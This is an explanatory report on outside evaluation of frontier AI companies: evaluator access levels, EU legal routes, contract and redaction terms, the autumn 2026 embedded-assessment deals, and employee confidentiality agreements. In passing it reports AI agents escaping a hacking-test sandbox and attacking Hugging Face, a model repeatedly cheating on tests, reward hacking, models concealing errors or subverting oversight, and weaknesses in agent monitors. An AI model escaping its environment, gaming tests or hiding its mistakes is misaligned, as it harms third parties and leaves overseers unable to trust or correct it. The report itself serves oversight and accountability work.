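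An auditor who trusts the developer's outputs can therefore learn a lot from a large number of queries, but one who suspects tampering needs access to the model's internals. The study did not test fine-tuning, training records or logs, so a developer cannot cite the diminishing returns it found as a reason to withhold them. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to sending queries did not.

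### What evaluators get now

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues reviewed what companies and evaluators had published about access. Evaluators could usually only query the model, sometimes seeing its chain of thought, and had days rather than weeks to do it. For other information, they often had to rely on what the company told them. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator getting white-box access to a closed model.

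They recommend three levels of access, matched to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code supports compliance with the AI Act and calls for signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define that term precisely.

- Access Level 1 covers queries to the model before release, including helpful-only and intermediate versions, with the chain of thought visible and the filters optional. Evaluators also get basic facts about the training data and more detail on safeguards. This might suit a minor update.
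- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed description of the company's own tests. It might suit a model with much greater abilities than the last.
- Access Level 3 adds full activations, a detailed breakdown of the training data and complete internal test reports. It might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and the third allows more. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which falls short of even the first level. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think Level 2 is "clearly within reach". OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo includes training data and lasts four months, both of which go beyond anything they found. Their review covers only public information, so companies may have given more access in private. Their reading of the Code is also open to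 dispute.

Apollo Research proposes a simpler rule that would give outside evaluators whatever access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. This rule would keep up with new testing methods, but it would do little at a company that does little testing of its own.

### How examiners get in

Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have run programmes that give approved researchers free credits to use their models. The credits allow more queries, but generally only to the models customers already use, with the same filters. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* claims that many companies block requests and limit what their models can do to stop researchers finding safety problems. Outsiders would struggle to prove that motive, because the same limits also stop abuse.

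Other programmes relax the filters for people who prove who they are. OpenAI has done this for security specialists, and Anthropic for some customers who work in biology. A specialist can then check whether the model helps with an attack or an experiment. But companies design these programmes for people who want to use the capability, and a critic without an employer may find it hard to show a need for it. Passing the identity check also doesn't give access to the training records.

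Government institutes get more access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of their filters, along with details of the design and known weaknesses. Companies are probably more willing to share with a government body because it can protect secrets and has no product to sell. But the arrangements are voluntary, and the British institute was among the examiners that had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

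### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

A law can require a company to give outside examiners access against its wishes. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers access to data for studying "systemic risks", such as harm to minors, elections or public health, with different rules for public and non-public data.

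Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts that anyone can read. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what their research needs. To get non-public data, they must also belong to a research organisation, such as a university, and promise to publish their results free of charge, so the chatbot tester could not get it if she worked alone.

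A national regulator, not the company, decides who gets non-public data. This regulator is the Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base. Researchers can apply there or to their own country's coordinator, which forwards the application. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request, either because it doesn't have the data or because disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative. The regulator decides whether to do so.

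Researchers can request any data they need to study a systemic risk. Under a *delegated act*, the detailed rules the European Commission adopted in July 2025, companies are expected to publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may also request data the catalogues leave out.

The route to non-public data opened in October 2025 and has moved slowly. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a research team's application for TikTok data, filed on the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the Irish regulator replied that the application failed five of the seven criteria, partly because the team had not proved its status or its independence from commercial interests. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that by 19 May regulators had received 49 applications,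 mostly for social media data, and were still assessing them.

The case of the social network X shows what enforcement can do for access to public data. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failures over researchers' access. X had accepted only 4.7 per cent of requests. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, describe how a Berlin court ordered X in February 2026 to give a civil society group free access to public data before the Hungarian elections. The ruling means researchers can sue where they are based. In July the Commission accepted X's promise of free access and better vetting. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that the promise will last, and notes that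 X had not granted direct access to any applicant listed in a tracker that researchers keep.

AI services came within these rules on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to be designated this way. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties, including data access, apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Ireland's regulator would probably handle applications for its non-public data.

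A university researcher might therefore obtain records of how often ChatGPT's search answers send young users to self-harm material. It is unclear whether she could get data on conversations that don't involve search. Model weights and training records seem even further from what the law was written to cover. Unreleased models have no public users whose risks she could study.

### Time, money and staff

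Access doesn't help evaluators much if they lack the time to use it. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. They have to rely on existing tests and often cannot build new ones or rerun those that fail. Longer tests tie up the developer's staff and can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluator tests the wrong version.

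Rare behaviour is expensive to test for because detecting it takes many runs. If a model sabotages one task in 1,000, an evaluator who runs 300 tasks has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no sabotage. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 runs. That many runs may cost little for short questions, but a single run of a long software task can take hours of computing. Limits on how fast an account can send queries add to the delay.

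Deeper access can make testing cheaper. An evaluator who can read a model's log-probabilities may see that a harmful reply has a one-in-1,000 chance without waiting for it to appear. Access to written records raises the cost, because somebody has to read them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three METR researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate, or 18 working days between them. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers also had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

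### Theft and misuse

Developers object that giving more people deep access increases the risk of leaks, and Charnock and colleagues agree. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and activations and gradients might help someone reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack without stealing anything.

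The usual technical solution is *structured access*, in which evaluators run approved operations on a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can give each evaluator a temporary account, restrict it to the tools the test requires and record how it is used. For the most sensitive work, evaluators can work at the developer's offices. *Secure enclaves*, which are protected areas of a computer's hardware, could let an evaluator run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues say such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to run.

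Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. A developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass them.

These measures protect weights fairly well, because evaluators never need a copy. They work less well against misuse of a helpful-only model, because a log may reveal the problem only after the evaluator has a dangerous answer. Screening evaluators matters more in that case, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities accredit them. Accreditation would also spare each developer from vetting every evaluator, though strict rules could shut out small organisations.

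Technical controls can't stop an evaluator from repeating what she has seen, so developers rely on non-disclosure agreements, which also limit what she can tell the public. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards, many of them routine in other industries, can probably contain the risks of Level 2. That seems reasonable for fine-tuning and log-probabilities, which companies have already offered to some outsiders. The case for Level 3 is less certain because, when Charnock and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet tried giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model.

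## Evaluators and auditors: contracts, payment and the right to publish

An evaluator signs a contract with a developer before seeing anything that isn't public. The contract largely determines how much of what the evaluator learns will reach anyone else, and outsiders have rarely been able to read these contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) notes that developers negotiate the terms case by case and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

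More terms have become public since then because some evaluators have negotiated the right to publish them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that will spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December 2026, has been unusually open about its terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains what its staff may see, who approves them and what they may not publish.

### Scope and staff

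Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI runs on its own models to detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, which means using a trick to score well on a task instead of doing it. Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and may read the models' raw chains of thought. They will also see a selection of OpenAI's tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing.

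A scope clause can limit an audit to one part of a company, and readers may take a true finding about that part as applying to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". A company may use dozens of versions of its models, so an auditor can correctly report that the flagship product is safe while staff use a riskier version with more permissions.

METR's first embedded assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts). METR may set its own priorities within that run, but if a smaller run produced a model that hides its mistakes, METR would have no reason to come across it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mother Jones reported, that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. A narrow question is more likely to get a proper answer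 in a short time, but it becomes a problem when a company cites the answer as evidence about things the assessment didn't cover.

Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. These disclosures don't require OpenAI to reveal any secrets, and they help readers see which conclusions to treat with caution.

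Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Developers have good reason to check people before giving them access to unreleased models. But the same power would let OpenAI reject a researcher known for harsh reports, and readers would find out only if the evaluator was free to tell them.

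### Confidentiality and review before publication

Technology companies routinely forbid the firms they work with from sharing confidential information without consent. AI developers' contracts with some evaluators do the same, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites a contract its reporters saw. If such a contract treats everything the company has not published as confidential, the evaluator needs the company's consent to publish its findings.

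Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may ask it to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything Transluce's staff will see at OpenAI. Transluce's main protection is that it can announce when a redaction has meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete version to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

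Another clause forbids Transluce to publish any results about internal-only models. If its staff found that such a model conceals errors from the employees who use it, they could tell OpenAI and the committee but could not include the finding in the public report. Developers now use their strongest models internally for months, so this clause keeps outsiders from seeing some of the findings they most need and are least able to get themselves.

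Confidentiality also affects who will talk to an evaluator. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story from NPR, reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's staff, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so the employee could not raise a concern with them privately. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

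Before publication, a right to comment lets a company correct mistakes in a report, a right to redact lets it remove passages, and a right of approval lets it stop the report altogether. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers, each company first received a private report and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies the draft for their information, without asking for approval. This order seems sensible because the companies had to decide which facts METR could disclose before they knew how it would use them.

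According to Lucas Sato of METR, the organization removed three things from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist on which OpenAI had given it assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that the removals did not affect the report's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document that was never meant as formal oversight. However, readers must take METR's word that the conclusions and tone were unaffected, and many of them treat these reports as oversight even if METR does not intend them that way.

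A company can reassure readers of a redacted report by having an outsider check what was removed. When Anthropic published a redacted report in 2026 on the risk that its model Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, it gave METR the full text. METR (2026) then assessed the redactions, including how much they covered and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons.

Companies can also delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before findings are published. A model's tendency to deceive may have no quick fix, so an open-ended delay could keep the finding private until after the model's release. A fixed deadline therefore matters more here than in ordinary security work.

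### Conflicts, payment and termination

Conflict-of-interest rules exist because readers need to know that an evaluator has no stake in a good result, and companies need to know that it will not share their secrets with a rival. According to Reuters, developers discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring those evaluators from working at another company at the same time. OpenAI's protocols, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include cooling-off periods.

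A rule against working for two companies would worsen the shortage of people who can do this work. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Such a rule would also make it harder to compare companies. METR's joint risk assessment involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so METR could ask similar questions about all four.

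Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. These would protect the public rather than the company, because an evaluator who hopes the company will hire them next year has a reason to be lenient now.

OpenAI pays Transluce no fee, but covers its computing and provides devices, infrastructure and a place to work. This removes the most obvious incentive to please OpenAI, but Transluce still depends on the company for its tools and for an invitation to return. The two already plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, looks the least like an examiner. OpenAI says Goodfire's work, which includes helping to debug training runs, is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and cites a report in The Information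 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Termination clauses attract less attention, perhaps because outsiders don't see them used. Companies taking part in METR's joint risk assessment could withdraw midway, and METR may not have been able to recruit them on other terms. But if a company can leave once an assessment starts to go badly, the finished reports will tend to describe companies with less to hide. Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials that companies abandoned and never published, and journals responded by requiring researchers to register trials in advance. AI evaluators could likewise announce each assessment when it begins, so that outsiders could at least tell when a report was missing.

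### The negotiations of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. He also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access, and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

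Evaluators tried to settle the details while the promises were fresh. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published an open letter, which more than 200 researchers later signed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and take no reward that depends on their findings.
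- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they may say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redaction has a time limit and covers only certain interests, such as privacy and security.
- The company does not retaliate, in court or otherwise, over unflattering findings, and the evaluator has funding that will survive such findings.
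- Evaluators get the access that senior employees doing similar risk assessments have, including private conversations with staff.

Several signatories run organisations that would do this work, so they were partly asking for better terms for themselves. The conditions may still be right, and most would serve readers equally well.

Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private talks than in their public promises. Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. They feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. One of these people said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

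Both companies partly disputed the description. Anthropic said this was not accurate for all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators until a working relationship had developed. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

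Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and at least one side in a negotiation benefits from disclosing the other's opening demands. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that some evaluators needed its approval to publish, about a month after Amodei had called for no editorial control.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may also describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are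 justified.

Only METR has these terms so far. Anthropic is building a three-tier system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch. Middle-tier evaluators see less than METR does but can also publish without approval. Lowest-tier evaluators, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The term "independent evaluators" can therefore cover groups with different access and publication rights, depending on their tier.

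OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Examines | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices, incidents | Access began in October 2026 | No approval needed, redactions in narrow categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow questions | Not announced | Anthropic's permission needed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Four months | Two reports, with possible redaction of confidential evidence |
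| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |

Transluce states that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's September pledge. That seems right on the published terms, since an employee investigating a safety problem does not need permission for each colleague she speaks to. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's freedom to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. That freedom lets outsiders check the gap between pledge and practice.

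Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the September letter, and two months later his organisation accepted terms for a pilot that do not meet several of the letter's conditions. Transluce presents the pilot as a first step. The pilot also shows how little bargaining power evaluators have, even when they agree among themselves, because the alternative was probably no pilot.

### How much confidence such work can give

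Even when an evaluator is free to publish, readers need to know how far to trust its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to indicate this, and an auditor would state the level along with the findings.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of a system, read its chain of thought, see some internal information |
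| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also inspect some model internals, training logs and records of decisions, and interview staff across the company |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Also inspect all models fully, monitor continuously and pursue any area of concern |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verify the company's claims even if it is actively trying to deceive the auditor |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and recommended it as the baseline for frontier AI. They wanted the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, but considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They also recommended that auditors give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version.

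The autumn agreements fit this scale only loosely. Transluce's pilot is as long as an AAL-1 audit but includes some of the deeper material of AAL-2. Apollo's four months and access to training data bring it closer to AAL-2, but it examines only subversion, while an AAL-2 audit would also cover how the company makes decisions and uses its computing power. METR's position at Anthropic may come closest, depending on what the six people get to see.

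Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are much less likely to catch deliberate deception, because the auditor relies on records the company selects. A company can also hand over an incomplete record without meaning to deceive, as happened in the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping the isolated environment of a hacking test. OpenAI let two employees of METR and one researcher from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, investigate how the agents had behaved and why. The investigation was limited to seven agreed questions.

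The parties had planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, but a more complete set of transcripts arrived only for the last visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on a partial record. The gaps may have been accidental, but three people working for two days could easily have missed them.

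They had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote afterwards that the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". More staff or a longer visit would have helped, so the limited time restricted what the inquiry could establish.

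OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings, and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

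This is the clearest published evidence that dependence on access affects what evaluators write, even when nobody threatens them. The concern was reasonable, since a report that frightened other companies into keeping investigators out could make the public less safe. But readers cannot tell which sentences would have been blunter without it. If a law required companies to admit investigators after a serious incident, investigators would have no reason to soften their reports to protect future access.

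### METR's money and its ties to the companies

Since METR says it takes no fees from AI companies, donors presumably paid its share of the salaries for the Hugging Face inquiry. It can afford this because, as it reported on its updates page in August 2026, it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. It had earlier received support through the Audacious Project, which channels philanthropic money into large projects.

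Developers also give METR substantial free computing. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to one of METR's accounts and used up $600,000 of credits over three weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. A model developer had given METR the credits free, and METR failed to notice the theft partly because its own usage is often that high. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems, possibly in search of access to frontier models. Companies can cite both incidents to justify restricting what evaluators take away from their offices. The incidents support strict security around secrets, but they have no bearing on whether a company should control an evaluator's conclusions.

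*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR's founder, Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated, METR would probably have to withdraw.

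The evidence on how closeness to AI companies affects evaluators is mixed. METR has published findings unfavorable to the companies, including new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and repeated cheating on tests by an unreleased OpenAI model. People who learned the subject inside AI companies are also among the few who know where to look for problems. But readers can't tell from the published criticism what METR left out or softened, and the Hugging Face report suggests that closeness does pull evaluators toward the companies.

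The point about revocable authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank cannot make its supervisors leave, but Anthropic could end METR's access. Only the bad publicity that would follow protects METR's position. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

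### Laws that require or regulate audits

A law can give an auditor rights that the company cannot withdraw, but most American measures so far leave companies a lot of choice.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators, and a developer that used none would satisfy the disclosure rule by saying so. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims, and adds that California will need to strengthen its system of outside assessment. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks, and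 the Illinois measure, SB 315, also brings in outside auditors.

In 2024 the California legislature passed a stronger rule, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, publish a redacted copy of the report, and show the full version to the state attorney general on request. This would have addressed much of the worry about redaction, because someone outside the company could have compared the two versions. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, and the bill barred auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations.

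Two later California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would have encouraged developers to submit to checks, but it would have protected them rather than the auditors, and given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would make it easier to hold bad auditors to account, but would do less to protect a good auditor whom a company wanted to silence.

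In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would bring the subject to the federal level, where legislation could also override state rules.

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised outside review, but the one-page text does not specify how reviewers should carry it out. It leaves the companies to choose the examiners and agree on payment and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI could probably have honoured the accord with much weaker agreements.

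Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so the developer does not choose its evaluator. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

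The public might not learn the results of such an evaluation, because the Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets but not to publish what they find. European officials could therefore discover that a model is dangerous and respond without researchers elsewhere knowing.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. They also promise not to retaliate over the testing or the published findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving user data alone. A company may normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bars publishing results on internal models and gives no expiry date. The Code protects only people testing released models, though,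 so embedded evaluators would still have to negotiate their own protection.

None of these American measures offers evaluators much protection if a company sues them for breach of confidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, which would leave careless auditors liable. The published terms at Anthropic and OpenAI do not oblige evaluators to tell a regulator about an imminent danger. Transluce can take its concerns to the Safety and Security Committee but would have to rely on the committee to act.

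### What happened to accountants

Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, an arrangement that failed badly at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, and Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron's managers.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act let companies keep paying their auditors, but it banned auditors of listed companies from selling those companies many other services and gave a committee of independent directors the power to hire and oversee auditors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

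The independence of AI evaluators depends less on who pays them than on who can dismiss them and what else they stand to lose. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI's management can decline to invite it back. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out equity and financial or operational dependence, although its first named embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, which partners with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum's first condition would seem to exclude this arrangement if the business is significant. Under the accountants' rules, someone other than the two companies would at least have reviewed it.

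American law also spares financial auditors some of the choice that METR and Redwood faced. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the company's board fails to deal with it, the Securities and Exchange Commission must be told, and private parties cannot sue the auditor over what it says in that report. An AI evaluator who found a model deceiving its developers would have no such duty to report it and no such protection from lawsuits.

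## Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements for employees

An outside evaluator can negotiate its contract with an AI developer and sometimes publish the terms. An engineer who joins the developer usually has to sign a standard confidentiality agreement before she starts work. If she later finds that a model in training is writing notes on how to hide its mistakes, she has already promised not to tell anyone outside the company.

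### What employees sign, and when

The NDA an employee signs at hiring typically covers everything non-public that she learns at work, whether or not it qualifies as a trade secret, and it continues after she leaves. She could still say publicly that she thinks the company is careless, as long as she reveals nothing confidential. A non-disparagement clause would prohibit that criticism too.

During employment, company policies set more detailed rules, such as which colleagues may see a document and which outsiders may hear about it. An employee who breaks them can be fired even if the company never sues. OpenAI gave this kind of reason for dismissing three safety researchers in October 2026. One of them, Mikita Balesni, who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, wrote that OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired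 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any intellectual property. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that OpenAI said it remained "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three disclosed. But anyone who talks to outside researchers for work has to judge in each conversation what is confidential, and the company decides afterwards whether they judged correctly.

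When an employee leaves, the company may offer severance pay in return for a promise not to sue, called a *release*, and often a non-disparagement clause. American contract law generally requires each side to give something, and the severance pay is the company's part. An employee who refuses to sign normally loses only the severance pay.

Equity makes it more expensive for employees to refuse these agreements. Shares granted to technology company employees usually *vest*, or become the employee's own, over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy director at Facebook (now Meta), lost 13,167 unvested share units when the company dismissed her in 2017. Her *Complaint* (2026) in her lawsuit against Meta values them at about $8 million at recent prices. Employees generally regard vested shares as pay they have already earned, but at a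 private company they may be able to sell them only when the company arranges a sale.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they had 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity. The news site Vox found two cases in which the documents expired after seven days. The agreement banned criticism of OpenAI for life, and even acknowledging that it existed was a breach, according to the Vox report quoted by Futurism. A former employee who signed the agreement and later broke it could also lose the equity.

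Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He has said that the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. On those figures, losing it would have left the family with roughly $350,000.

Sam Altman apologised after the Vox report. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Cybernews' *OpenAI walks back restrictions in employee exit contracts* reports that Vox then obtained documents, signed by Altman in April 2023, that gave the company "near-arbitrary" power to take back equity. His signature shows that he formally approved this power, though it doesn't prove that he had read the provision.

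On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of past employees. The exception may matter more than the number of people it covers suggests, because mutual clauses are more likely when a senior person negotiates an exit individually. The following month OpenAI said it would treat current and former staff alike in share sales.

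Kokotajlo seems to have kept his shares. If OpenAI's account is accurate, no one ever lost vested units under the forfeiture clause. The clause could still have kept people quiet, since few would risk most of their savings to test whether the company would enforce it. Counting forfeitures or lawsuits would miss this effect.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

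The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

1. Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
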